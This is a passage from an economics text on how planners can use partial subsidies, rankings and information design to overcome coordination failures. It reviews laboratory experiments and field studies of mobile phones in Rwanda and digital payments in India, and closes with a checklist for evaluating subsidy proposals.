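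The planner can do better by sometimes giving the same encouraging signal in the bad state. Suppose both investors always see it when the state is good, and half the time when it is bad. On seeing it, they believe the state is good with probability two-thirds, and their expected payoffs are as follows:

| | First investor | Second investor |
|---|---|---|
| Invests alone | −1 | −2 |
| Both invest | 2 | 1 |

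This signal is not enough, because neither investor wants to invest alone. But suppose investor 1 comes first in the order two-thirds of the time. If each counts on the other to invest only when the other comes before her, investor 1 expects (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0, and investor 2 expects (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0. If the planner sends the encouraging signal slightly less often in the bad state, both expected payoffs become positive.

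The planner then adds private numbered signals, much like the employer's. An investor with the lowest number is almost certain that the state is good and invests regardless of what the other does. This gives an investor with the next number a reason to invest, and so on up the numbers. Both therefore invest whenever the encouraging signal appears, and the average number of investors rises from 1 to almost 1.5. If the planner could also choose the equilibrium, she could raise the average to 1.9. Koh and colleagues show that this kind of gap disappears in their dynamic setting, where the planner can release information while people are acting.

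The extra investment lowers the investors' average profits from 2.5 and 2, when they know the state, to about 1.5 and 0.75 under the planner's signals, because both sometimes invest in the bad state. In this example, a planner who cares about the investors would tell them the state, since each would then invest exactly when investing is profitable.

Information can be more useful to the four firms, which may stay out even when investing together would benefit them all. *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) describes a simpler method for identical participants. The planner announces whether the state is above a threshold, then gives each participant a noisy private signal. Everyone invests when the state is above the threshold, provided that investing is worthwhile on average under the uniform belief.

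Suppose x is spread evenly between −16 and 16 and the firms know nothing more about it. If the planner announces that x is above −2, its average value is 7. A firm with the uniform belief then expects 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 from investing, so the condition holds. The announcement alone would leave "none invest" as an equilibrium, since a lone investor expects to lose 3. Suitably designed private signals eliminate that equilibrium, so the planner achieves the efficient outcome without promising any money.

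The planner could use the same method to set the threshold at almost −8. She would do this if she wanted only to maximize investment, even though firms that invest together lose money when x is below −2. On average, the firms would then be no better off than if they had known x and received no help.

The planner must learn x, and the firms must trust her to follow the announced rules even when she would prefer to send a different message. She also needs to know more about x than the firms do. If their signals of x are already nearly exact, as in the earlier comparison of subsidies, she has almost nothing left to reveal and must rely on payments or guarantees.

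## What laboratory experiments show about subsidies

A planner can rely on a ranking or a partial subsidy only if people respond to it as intended when they are unsure what others will do. Economists test this in laboratories, where they set the payoffs, pay participants according to their choices and can ask each person what they expect the others to do.

### How people play without a subsidy

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on coordination failure. Students in groups of 14 to 16 repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times her own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. A student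 who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

In the first round, 31 per cent of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. But one cautious member is enough to lower a whole group's choices, and by the tenth round 72 per cent chose 1. When students played in fixed pairs instead, most pairs settled on 7.

The difference comes from how confident each student must be about the others' choices. A student who chooses 2 instead of 1 gains 10 cents if nobody else chooses 1 and loses 10 cents if anybody does. With one partner, she needs to be 50 per cent sure that her partner won't choose 1. With 15 others, she needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of them. Crawford (1991) concluded in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that strategic uncertainty appears to drive these results and that the traditional refinements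 of Nash equilibrium do not explain them.

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory of global games in 2004. In their experiment, each member of a group of 15 chose between a safe payment and a risky option. The risky option paid an amount Y if enough of the group chose it, and fewer people were needed when Y was higher. Some groups saw Y exactly, while in others each person saw a private signal close to Y. The theory predicts a single switching point, the value above which people take the risk, only for the groups with private signals, but nearly everyone used a switching point in both settings. The groups that saw Y exactly took the risk at lower values of Y, so they coordinated better. Their switching points tended to lie between the global-game prediction and the point that would have been best for the group.

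In this experiment, people who knew the payoffs were more willing to take the risk than the theory predicts for people who don't know them. This is encouraging for partial subsidies, because their theoretical guarantee fails when everybody knows the payoffs.

In 2009 the same economists measured strategic uncertainty the way others measure attitudes to risk, by finding the safe amount that a person considers as good as the gamble. People in groups of 4, 7 or 10 chose between various safe amounts and an option that paid €15 if a given share of the other members also chose it. In a group of four, someone with the uniform belief who needs two of the three others puts the chance of success at one-half, so she should prefer any safe amount above €7.50. If she needs all three, the chance falls to one-quarter and the threshold to €3.75. Behaviour was fairly predictable, even though the games had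 several equilibria and people played them without learning the results of earlier choices. A player who followed the global-game prediction for very small errors would have done well against the participants' choices.

Small details can still shift behaviour, as Rigos (2022) found by changing only a visual feature of a two-player investment game. When the display prompted players to raise their probability of investing gradually as conditions improved, their average behaviour matched the risk-dominant equilibrium. When it prompted them to switch abruptly, they came closer to the equilibrium with higher payoffs. In these experiments, predictions based on risk dominance and its many-player version are either about right or too pessimistic, so a planner who uses them to calculate her subsidy is more likely to pay too much than too little.

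### Paying two players out of six

Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, studied what happens when a planner subsidizes only a third of a group. Their game models airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own luggage is still at risk from bags that other airlines transfer to it, so screening is worth more to it when the others also screen.

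In each of 20 rounds, six players decided whether to protect themselves. Protection cost 32 Talers, a laboratory currency worth $1 per 50 Talers.

| Other players who protect | Average loss with protection, including its cost | Average loss without protection | Gain from protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 80 | −19 |
| 1 | 91 | 75 | −16 |
| 2 | 81 | 69 | −12 |
| 3 | 68 | 61 | −7 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
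| 5 | 32 | 40 | 8 |

In half of the design, players lost exactly these amounts. In the other half, a player lost either 100 Talers or nothing at random, and the figures in the table were averages. In 25 of the 48 groups, two of the six players received a subsidy of 22 Talers for protecting themselves.

The subsidy makes protection the dominant action for the two players who receive it, but a third player would still lose 12 by joining them, so it is an equilibrium for only those two to protect. Divide and conquer would require payments of 19, 16, 12 and 7 to four players, a total of 54, whereas the experimenters offered 44. Heijmans's formula would give each of the six players about 7.7, a total of 46.

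The next table shows how often players protected themselves over all 20 rounds. It also shows how many groups averaged at least five protected members in the last five rounds, and how many averaged at most two.

| Condition | Groups | Protection rate | At least five protected | At most two protected | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain losses, no subsidy | 13 | 64% | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Certain losses, subsidy | 13 | 74% | 5 | 1 | 7 |
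| Random losses, no subsidy | 10 | 71% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Random losses, subsidy | 12 | 79% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If players held the uniform belief, none would protect without a subsidy, because their average gain from protecting would be −7.7. Yet in the groups where losses were certain, players chose to protect nearly two-thirds of the time, and seven of those 13 groups finished with almost everyone protected.

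When losses were random, the subsidy seems to have raised the share of successful groups from a fifth to a half. When losses were certain, fewer groups failed completely with the subsidy, but fewer succeeded too. Gong and colleagues suspect that the subsidy crowded out other reasons to cooperate. In a survey after the game with certain losses, 43 per cent of players said the lower cost was the only reason to choose protection, compared with 22 per cent in the game with random losses.

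There are too few groups to conclude much from these differences. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as two successes in ten against six in twelve about one time in five. The difference between seven and five successes out of 13 is weaker evidence still. Gong and colleagues report that the subsidy's effect on individual choices is highly significant, but their test accounts only for differences between individuals and not for how the six people in a group react to each other. Comparing the 48 group averages gives an increase of about 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so chance could explain this result too.

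The second session adds some support. Groups that had played 20 rounds without a subsidy then played another 20 with one. Their protection rate rose from 64 to 79 per cent when losses were certain, and from 71 to 76 per cent when they were random. In the first session, the players' total earnings minus the cost of the subsidy were 7 per cent higher in the subsidized groups than in the unsubsidized groups.

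### What the unpaid players did

A planner who pays only some participants needs the others to notice and respond. Before each choice, Gong and colleagues asked players how many of the other five they expected to protect themselves. The average answer was about 3.3 in groups with no subsidy and 3.6 among the unpaid players in subsidized groups. The difference was small even though the unpaid players knew that the subsidy gave two of the other five every reason to protect themselves.

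The unpaid players' behaviour changed even less. The paid players chose protection 91 per cent of the time. If that figure covers all 20 rounds, the unpaid players in their groups must have chosen it about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in groups with no subsidy. Most of the improvement therefore came from the paid players. Gong and colleagues found that the unpaid players were more likely to protect themselves than players in the unsubsidized groups, but the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test.

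The 91 per cent figure is also a reason for caution about rankings, because these players turned down protection in about one round in eleven even though it gave them a better average result whatever the others did.

### When the payments stopped

The groups that began with a subsidy then played an unannounced second session of 20 rounds without one. With random losses, the protection rate stayed at 79 per cent. With certain losses, it fell from 74 to 68 per cent, and the groups again split into those where nearly everyone protected themselves and those where hardly anyone did.

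Gong and colleagues conclude that temporary subsidies can have lasting effects when people face random losses. They suggest that a planner in that situation should spread a limited budget over many groups, subsidizing each one only temporarily. When losses are certain, the planner may have to keep paying the subsidy, and it may even be counterproductive.

The evidence that the subsidy did harm is weak. The rate after the subsidy, 68 per cent, is still higher than the 64 per cent rate for groups that had never received one. In the game with random losses, protection may have persisted for reasons that have little to do with coordination, because 78 per cent of the players thought protection was the safer option. Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to keep buying protection even if she expects the others to stop. A planner can't count on the same effect if participants see joining as the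 risky choice.

### Half the cost for everyone, or the full cost for two

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, compared equal subsidies for everyone with full subsidies for a few people. Seven students each had 30 cents per round and could pay 4 cents to reduce the risk of losing 24. As in the airline game, protection was worth more to a student when others also bought it. One scheme halved the cost for everyone, and the other covered the full cost for two people. Shafran assumed that these two would protect themselves and recruited only the other five, who played the game on that basis.

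Five groups played each version and five played without a subsidy. Halving the cost raised the share of students who bought protection by 26 percentage points. Paying for two people raised it by only 6 points among the other five, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once Shafran allowed for lasting differences between groups.

The comparison favours the equal subsidy because it had a larger budget. If everyone bought protection, halving the cost would take 14 cents per round, compared with 8 cents for the two full subsidies. The theory also predicts the result. A student with the uniform belief needs another 1.36 cents to want protection, so a subsidy of 2 cents is enough. Once two people are certain to protect themselves, the other five still need another 0.64 cents on average, and the next to join would lose 2.08 cents. The two full subsidies were therefore too few to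 work under either theory.

The 6-point figure also excludes the two people who receive the full subsidies. In a group of seven where 40 per cent would buy protection anyway, the full subsidies would add 1.2 protected people among the two recipients and 0.3 among the other five, or 1.5 in total. The equal subsidy would add 1.8, so the gap between the two schemes is much smaller than the figures of 26 and 6 points suggest.

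Luck strongly influenced the students' choices. An unprotected student who had just suffered a loss was 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round, though the loss gave no new information about the odds. Students were no more likely to buy protection if it had been the best response to the others' choices in the previous round. Only about 3 per cent of rounds ended in an equilibrium. When Shafran removed the cost of protection and adjusted the risks to keep average payoffs the same, the share rose to 10 per cent, then fell back to 4 per cent when the original game returned. People who judge a decision by its outcome have trouble learning how others' choices affect their own payoffs, which may be why most of Gong and colleagues' unsubsidized groups with random losses finished between the two equilibria.

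### The same budget, divided equally or by rank

Heijmans and Suetens avoided the problem of unequal budgets because their ranking and risk-dominance schemes cost the same. The risk-dominance subsidies increased coordination more effectively or at a lower cost.

If people reasoned as divide and conquer assumes, a ranking could not do worse than the other scheme, because "all invest" would be the only equilibrium. The four-firm example shows one way a ranking can fail in practice. The table gives how confident a firm must be that each of the others will invest before it invests itself, at x = 0, when both schemes cost 16.

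| Firm | Subsidy of 4 to each firm | Ranking with a tax of 2 on Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Firm 2 | 50% | 33% |
| Firm 3 | 50% | 67% |
| Firm 4 | 50% | 100% |

The average is 50 per cent in both columns. But if every firm thinks each of the others is 65 per cent likely to invest, all four invest with equal subsidies, while Firms 3 and 4 stay out under the ranking. Members of Gong and colleagues' unsubsidized groups were about this confident, expecting about 3.3 of the other five to take part. Firm 4 needs less confidence if the planner doesn't tax it, but the level is still high, at 83 per cent.

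In theory, Firm 4 should be much more confident than that under the ranking, since it can see that Firm 1 has received 10. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the unpaid players' confidence rose by only a small part of what the theory predicts. If most people are like them, a ranking gives the largest payments to firms that would have joined for less and relies on the unpaid firms being nearly certain that the others will join.

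The ranking would instead do better in a pessimistic group. If each firm put the probability at 40 per cent, no firm would invest under equal subsidies, but Firms 1 and 2 still would under the ranking. A planner can therefore learn a lot about which scheme to choose by asking participants beforehand what they expect the others to do.

Experiments on exclusive contracts are more favourable to divide and conquer. In 2009 Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier ran an experiment in which a seller tried to sign up enough buyers to keep a rival out of the market. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, buyers who could talk to each other resisted more successfully and got better offers. Exclusion became more common again when the seller could make different offers to buyers who talked. Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens later found that approaching buyers one after another also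 led to more exclusion, but cost the seller much more than the theory predicts.

These sellers wanted an outcome that hurt the buyers, so they had to divide buyers who could otherwise have agreed to refuse. The planner wants the same outcome as the four firms, so she has less need to treat them differently from one another if they can talk.

### Unequal pay and conflicting ideas of fairness

Rankings may also have performed worse because people dislike unequal pay for the same work. Sebastian Goerg, Sebastian Kube and Ro'i Zultan examined this in *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), an experiment based on Winter's theory of teams, and found that unequal rewards for identical workers can raise output by making it easier to coordinate. The effect depended strongly on the production technology, as in Winter's theory. Equal treatment was neither necessary nor sufficient for high performance. So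 people do not automatically refuse to cooperate because a colleague earns more, and resentment is unlikely to fully explain Heijmans and Suetens's result.

Fairness has a different role when participants must also agree on how to share a cost. In *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success*, Baranski, Reuben and Riedl (2025) had 47 groups of four play such a game for 20 rounds. Each member decided how many points to contribute to a common project. If the group's contributions reached 60 points, every member received a benefit. Otherwise, the contributions were lost.

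In 15 of the groups, every member had 30 points and would gain 30 from the project. In another 16, two members had 60 points instead of 30. In the last 16, all had 30 points, but two would gain 60 from the project instead of 30. Everyone knew about these differences, which did not change the equilibria. Nobody contributes in the bad equilibrium, and many divisions of the 60 points are equally efficient.

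Before they played, participants decided how much each member of another group should contribute, as a neutral arbitrator would. One decision per group took effect, so participants had a reason to take the task seriously. They also earned points for correctly guessing what their fellow members had decided.

When members were alike, they shared one view of what was fair, which was an equal contribution of 15 each. When they differed, they agreed that the project should go ahead but disagreed about who should pay. In the groups with unequal endowments, for example, ordinary ideas of fairness lead to quite different contributions:

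| Idea of fairness | Each member with 30 points | Each member with 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 15 | 15 |
| Equal shares of what each member has | 10 | 20 |
| Equal final earnings | 0 | 30 |

The groups whose members were alike completed the project more often, mainly because the mixed groups often couldn't keep it going once they had succeeded. Successful combinations of contributions were much more stable when they matched some idea of fairness, but mixed groups reached these combinations less often. Baranski and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to disagreement about what is fair.

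Unequal productivity may disrupt coordination less than unequal endowments. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes experiments in which pairs of players tried to reach a threshold. Unequal endowments led to conflicting expectations and more failures to reach it. Unequal productivity did not, because both players contributed the same amount, although it would have been more efficient for the more productive player to contribute more.

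The four firms have no such division to agree on, because each can only invest or stay out. Baranski and colleagues' finding is more relevant to schemes in which participants choose how much to pay, or in which the planner funds the subsidy by charging some of them. The planner can avoid some of the disagreement by setting each person's contribution herself, which is easiest to defend when the participants are alike.

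### Raising the reward after a failure

Many planners start with a group that has already failed to coordinate. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper recreated this situation in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). In groups of four, people playing a firm's employees each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost the employee 5 points, and every employee received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. In the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points, and most groups sank to very low effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points.

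Effort rose after the bonus increased, but larger increases worked no better than smaller ones. Once groups had reached a higher level of effort, cutting the bonus had little effect.

An employee with the uniform belief thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that all three colleagues will join her in working more. She would therefore want a bonus of at least 20, so the theory predicts that even 14 should fail. Brandts and Cooper's results suggest that raising the bonus can also work as a signal. Everyone sees the increase at once and knows that the others have seen it, which gives a stuck group an occasion to try again. If so, a planner could begin with a modest, well-publicized increase before committing to the full amount the formula requires.

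A designer should not withdraw a subsidy too quickly. *Stand by Me* (Brandts, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) studied groups stuck in coordination failure whose more able members could help the others. Help made the groups more likely to escape when the helpers had to commit to it for an extended period. When helpers could decide again each round, they tended to stop too soon.

Making participation visible can also help, and may cost less than a bonus. In an experiment by Masiliūnas (2017), players first chose an action and then decided whether to pay to show it to their group. Half of the groups recovered from a coordination failure when showing the action was cheap, but none did when it was expensive. A player who moves first loses money at the start and gains only if the others follow, so the attempt is worthwhile largely because others can see it. A public register of who has invested might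 help the four firms in the same way, provided they decide repeatedly.

### Small groups, repeated play and low stakes

Most of these experiments used groups of two to seven people. In a study of 718 children and teenagers, Sutter found that smaller groups, larger incentives and the belief that others would choose efficiently all made the efficient choice more likely. Success in a group of four is therefore weak evidence about a scheme for hundreds of firms, especially if one defector can ruin the project, as in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's game. Size should matter less when each participant adds a little to the others' profits, because losing one participant then does little damage.

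The players also usually had 10 to 20 rounds to learn about each other, whereas a firm may build a factory only once. Over repeated rounds, coordination can improve in a group that starts badly or break down in one that starts well. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, notes that experimenters have struggled to separate the effects of payoffs from those of feedback and repetition. For a one-off investment, the first round of an experiment is often a better guide than the last. In Gong and colleagues' first five rounds, when losses were certain, the protection rate was 72 per cent with a subsidy and 61 per cent without one. When losses were random, the rates were 81 and 74 per cent.

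Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, a player who protected herself when all the others did gained 8 Talers, or 16 cents, but the experimenters paid only one participant in five for the game itself, so the right decision was worth about 3 cents on average. In Shafran's game without subsidies, it was worth 0.8 cents. People may reason less carefully for such small amounts than a firm would with a large investment at risk, which would make the chain of reasoning in a ranking look less reliable than it is. But a firm that could go bankrupt may also demand more confidence in the others than a student who might lose a few cents.

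The experimenters also told players the full payoffs or odds, which makes the results a demanding test of partial subsidies. But everybody in these subsidy experiments knew that the group would gain if all took part, so the results don't cover the risk that a planner overestimates the spillovers or pays for investment that is not worthwhile.

A planner who can run her own trial should treat each group as one observation and give each scheme the same budget. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the average protection rates of similar groups had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With that much variation, she would need roughly 75 groups per scheme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Comparing two schemes in groups of six would take about 900 people, more than three times as many as Gong and colleagues recruited for all four of their conditions.

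## Measuring the payoffs and ending the subsidy in real markets

Unlike an experimenter, a planner in a real market has to estimate what it costs each participant to join and how each one's gain depends on how many others join. She also has to work out whether participation is stuck at a low level or just growing slowly.

### What the planner needs to know

Costs are usually the easiest to find, because equipment and installation have prices. Spillovers are harder, because a market with strong spillovers tends to settle where either every firm invests or none does. If the four firms have never invested, the planner has no record of what an investor gains when one, two or three others also invest. If they have always invested, she sees only what each earns when all four invest.

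The partial subsidy depends on the average over all these cases. Suppose the planner learns that each firm gains 12 when everyone invests and assumes that the gain rises in equal steps as the others join. For a target of X = 0, she offers 4 each. If a firm gains nothing until all three others have joined, the average spillover is 3 and the right subsidy is 7. Her offer of 4 would leave the switching point at 3 instead of 0. She could avoid the mistake by running a trial in similar towns, paying one firm to invest in some and two or three in others, and comparing the investors' profits.

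To tell a stuck market from a slow one, she needs to know how this year's participation affects next year's. Here are two invented markets:

| Share taking part this year | Next year, slow market | Next year, market with a critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 27% | 15% |
| 40% | 49% | 40% |
| 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% |

One market slowly reaches 80 per cent participation without help, so a subsidy only brings the benefits forward. The other has a critical mass of 40 per cent. If a subsidy there raises participation from 20 to 30 per cent, the gain disappears after the payments stop, but if it raises participation past 40 per cent, the gain lasts. A planner who only has data from places with participation above 60 per cent can't tell which market she is in.

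Electric vehicles may face such a hurdle, because drivers want charging stations and charging companies want drivers. Li, Tong and colleagues, in *The market for electric vehicles*, found evidence of this feedback in 353 American metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2013. Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, estimated that more than half of metropolitan areas faced a critical-mass constraint, meaning that adoption would fall back to zero if the market failed to overcome it. They found that a subsidy aimed at those areas could be much more effective. A planner who uses Sákovics and Steiner's rule to choose among the participants in one project can use this result to choose among markets.

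Slow growth doesn't rule out a coordination problem. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues show in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* that people may sensibly wait for others to adopt a payment app first, which makes adoption gradual. In their model, fitted to the Costa Rican app SINPE, the best subsidy leads everyone to adopt.

A split between successful and unsuccessful places also does not prove that there are two equilibria. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Mobile Network Adoption* describes small phone networks at seven sites in the rural Philippines. At four of them, 94 per cent of households joined. But those four communities had no way to make phone calls before, so the networks were worth more to them from the start.

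### Separating spillovers from shared conditions

Suppose firms gain nothing from one another and investing costs each of them 10. In one town the return x is 11, so every firm invests. In another town it is 9, so none do. A researcher who can't observe x will find that firms always do what their neighbours do, and may conclude that the spillovers are huge. Economists call this the reflection problem, after work by Charles Manski.

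The mistake would be expensive. A planner who believed in the spillovers might pay the firms in the second town to invest, expecting them to keep investing after the subsidy ended. They would stop as soon as the payments stopped, and each firm would have lost 1, not counting the subsidy, in every period it invested.

One solution is to find something that changes one group's behaviour and affects a second group only through the first. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues use the age of the population in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*. Younger Indians are far more likely to pay by phone, which gives shops in younger districts a stronger reason to accept phone payments. The researchers use historical fertility to isolate age differences that arose before the technology existed. Their method would still overstate the spillover if younger districts also had younger shopkeepers who liked new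 technology for its own sake. In their model, too few businesses adopt the technology, which is the usual argument for a subsidy.

Another solution is to measure how much people use each connection after they join.

### Mobile phones in Rwanda

In 2008 the Rwandan government bought 53,352 basic mobile phones, equal to about 8 per cent of those already in the country. It distributed them at a reduced price through 15 of the country's 30 districts, and recipients made few of the repayments they owed. Björkegren and Karaca (2020), in *The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies*, evaluated the programme using 5.3 billion records from the dominant phone company.

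Comparing the districts that took part in the programme with those that didn't may understate its effect. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of households with a phone rose by 36 percentage points in both groups, so the comparison shows no effect. But the participating districts were poorer and more rural, and might have fallen behind without the programme. The benefits also crossed district boundaries, because people elsewhere gained contacts to call and some of the phones ended up in cities.

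Björkegren and Karaca instead valued each link between two people by the calls they later made. Callers paid by the second, so a call had to be worth at least its price, and changes in prices and coverage helped them estimate how much more. If two neighbours bought phones when a new tower went up but never called each other, this method counts them as having no direct influence on each other.

In their model, each person chooses when to buy by weighing the value of calling contacts who have phones against the falling price of a handset. To measure the effect of the subsidy, the researchers removed it from the model and let the recipients choose new purchase dates. They then let the recipients' contacts respond, then the contacts' contacts, until nobody wanted to change their date.

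The answer depends on how long the recipients would otherwise have waited, which their acceptance of a cheap phone does little to reveal. Björkegren and Karaca therefore report two bounds:

| | Recipients would have waited 7 months longer | Recipients would have waited 2 months longer |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain to society | $2.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Share of the phone company's extra revenue that came from nonrecipients | 76% | 73% |
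| Share of the benefit to phone users that went to nonrecipients | 63% | 23% |

The subsidy cost $0.63 million, and the researchers estimated a social return of at least 51 per cent. These figures cover the 41,225 phones they could trace. If the untraced phones were wasted, the net gain would be about $0.16 million smaller.

The two cases that Björkegren and Karaca call the lower and upper equilibrium are bounds on an estimate, not two outcomes between which a subsidy could tip the market. Their simulations also leave out people who still had no phone in May 2009. The study is good evidence that a subsidy can pay for itself by speeding up a growing network, but it is much less informative about rescuing a network stuck at low adoption.

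It also shows why she should track the product after distributing it. About a quarter of recipients mainly used their phones outside rural areas, and 624 phones passed through middlemen. Recipients made about 38 calls a month, the same as people who bought phones at full price around that time. Resale therefore did little to reduce the phones' use, but it undermined the aim of helping rural areas.

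Giving phones to the people who would eventually have the most contacts would have produced more than six times the gain of giving them to those who would have the fewest. The government couldn't have known who these people were, but it could have given existing subscribers vouchers to pass on to friends. This would have roughly doubled the programme's benefits under either bound, assuming that each subscriber would have chosen the friend without a phone whom he would later call most.

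### Electronic payments in India

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government cancelled the country's two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. Banks couldn't replace them quickly, so cash remained scarce until early 2017. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used the shortage to study a digital wallet that shops could accept without paying fees or buying equipment. The shortage resembled a temporary subsidy because it made the wallet more attractive than cash for a few months, although it also did considerable economic damage.

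New notes went first to "chest banks", which distribute currency locally, so the cash shortage was worse in districts where these banks held a smaller share of deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed by this measure, the number of shops using the wallet rose by about 20 per cent more. New shops also kept joining faster in these districts throughout the spring, after cash had returned.

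The important evidence of spillovers is that new shops kept joining after cash was available again. If joining had a large one-off cost, shops that paid it during the shortage might have stayed even without spillovers. But that cost would not have given new shops a reason to join, as a growing number of users would.

The increase in the value of transactions was also about 19 per cent smaller for every 50 kilometres between a district and the nearest city where many shops already used the wallet. This estimate compares districts in the same state and adjusts for their distance from the state capital. Distance from these cities did not predict changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, so general enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the pattern.

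Shops might also have been learning from their neighbours how useful the wallet was. Crouzet and colleagues therefore looked at shops that had used it before the shortage and had little left to learn. These shops' transactions doubled by May 2017, which suggests that the growing number of users mattered more than learning.

The researchers then estimated a model in which a shop's profit from the wallet rises in a straight line with the share of other shops that use it. In normal times, a shop earns 2.6 per cent less with the wallet than with cash if no other shops use it, and 3.6 per cent more if all do. Without this spillover, the rise in adoption after several months would have been about 45 per cent smaller. That estimate falls to about 25 per cent if the shortage reduced the appeal of cash for eight months instead of three. It also depends on the straight-line assumption, because most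 districts stayed far from full adoption.

The model can compare a short, sharp shock with longer, milder ones that have the same total cost, measured by the shortfall of cash over time:

| | Initial size of shock | Time for half of it to fade | Average rise in adoption after three years | Standard deviation across districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shock | 21.5% | 0.9 months | 6.4 points | 18.6 points |
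| Highest average adoption | 14.2% | 1.4 months | 8.8 points | 23.6 points |
| More weight on even adoption | 10.7% | 1.9 months | 7.8 points | 19.9 points |

Spreading the same cost over a longer time raises average adoption. One likely reason is that shops in the model can switch only about once every six months, so a brief shock ends before many can respond. If the shortage had faded in one month instead of three, adoption would have risen by only about 1 percentage point.

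Crouzet and colleagues recommend smaller, longer interventions to policymakers who want even adoption across regions. Their figures only partly support this. The mildest shock in the table leaves adoption more even across districts than the shock that maximises adoption, but slightly less even than the actual shock did.

### When the payments can stop

Suppose x = 1 and the four firms decide each year whether to invest. A subsidy of 4 lowers the switching point to 0, so all four invest. The planner then ends the subsidy. If each firm expects the others to do what they did last year, it expects to earn 1 + 12 − 10 = 3, so it invests again. The firms can keep investing for years, and the planner has solved the problem with a temporary payment.

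In the global-game calculation, by contrast, if the firms receive new signals each year and ignore what happened the year before, the switching point returns to 4 and all of them leave. To stay at x = 1, a firm must be 75 per cent confident that each of the others will invest. Last year's success may make it that confident, but under the uniform belief its confidence is only 50 per cent.

In Crouzet and colleagues' model, which lies between these two cases, shops can change their minds only occasionally and conditions keep fluctuating. The model still has only one equilibrium, but the switching point depends on how many shops already use the wallet. The same reasoning applies to a firm that reconsiders at x = 1 while the other three are investing and can't all leave at once. It stays if it expects them to keep investing for at least three-quarters of the time until its next chance to leave.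 A firm that reconsiders when no others are investing would also need them to invest for at least three-quarters of that time, but it has far less reason to expect this.

One-off costs also help sustain participation. If 6 of the cost of 10 pays for a building that a firm buys only once, continuing costs 4 a year. Even by the global-game calculation, the switching threshold for firms that already have the building is 4 − 6 = −2, so they stay at x = 1. New firms still face the full cost of 10. If old firms close and no new ones replace them, participation will slowly fall, even though none of the original investors chose to leave.

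The Indian evidence contradicts a quick return to the old switching point. The number of shops using the wallet did not fall back when cash returned, and mobile wallet transactions nationwide kept growing until at least the end of 2019, though other factors were also affecting growth by then. But the cash shortage had weaker effects far from the established centres. That fits the idea that the effects of temporary help last only where it brings participation past a critical mass, and it suggests that places with few users need help for longer.

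The Rwandan case does not really test what happens when a subsidy is withdrawn, because the recipients kept their phones and did not have to decide again whether to buy one. Participants in the laboratory did have to decide again. After the subsidy ended, protection held steady when losses were random but slipped when losses were certain.

A planner should therefore keep paying until newcomers would join without a subsidy. She can test this by first ending payments to new participants in a few randomly chosen markets. If people there keep joining, she can stop elsewhere; otherwise, she can resume payments before existing participants start to leave. She should announce this rule at the start, so that nobody delays joining hoping for a better offer. She also needs enough money to reach the critical mass, because a firm deciding whether to build something durable will consider what happens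 after the payments end.

Some subsidies may also need to continue because buyers may ignore the benefits to other users, even in a thriving network. A new phone, for example, benefits everyone who wants to call its owner. Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy*, show how correcting for these ignored benefits can be separated from coordinating adoption. In their model, the subsidies that support the efficient outcome sometimes leave other equilibria in place, and a temporary extra policy that costs nothing is then enough to remove them. They also describe an "abundance trap", in which high participation is not worth preserving because the economy would do better to dismantle technology it has already adopted.

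### Judging a proposed scheme

| What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The cost of joining, with one-off and yearly costs listed separately | The proposal gives only the purchase price |
| A participant's gain when few, half and all of the others take part | All the data come from places where nearly everyone has joined |
| Evidence that one participant's choice changes another's | The only evidence is that neighbours adopt at the same time |
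| A forecast of adoption without the subsidy | The proposal treats slow growth as proof that the market is stuck |
| The number of existing users in each area | Every area gets the same short subsidy, including those with almost no users |
| Records of who uses the product and where | Officials count only the units they have distributed |
| Participants' profits before the subsidy | Everyone has joined, but each earns less than the subsidy |
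| The number of newcomers who join without payment | Reports give only total participation |
| A rule for ending the payments and enough money to follow it | The end date depends only on the budget year |
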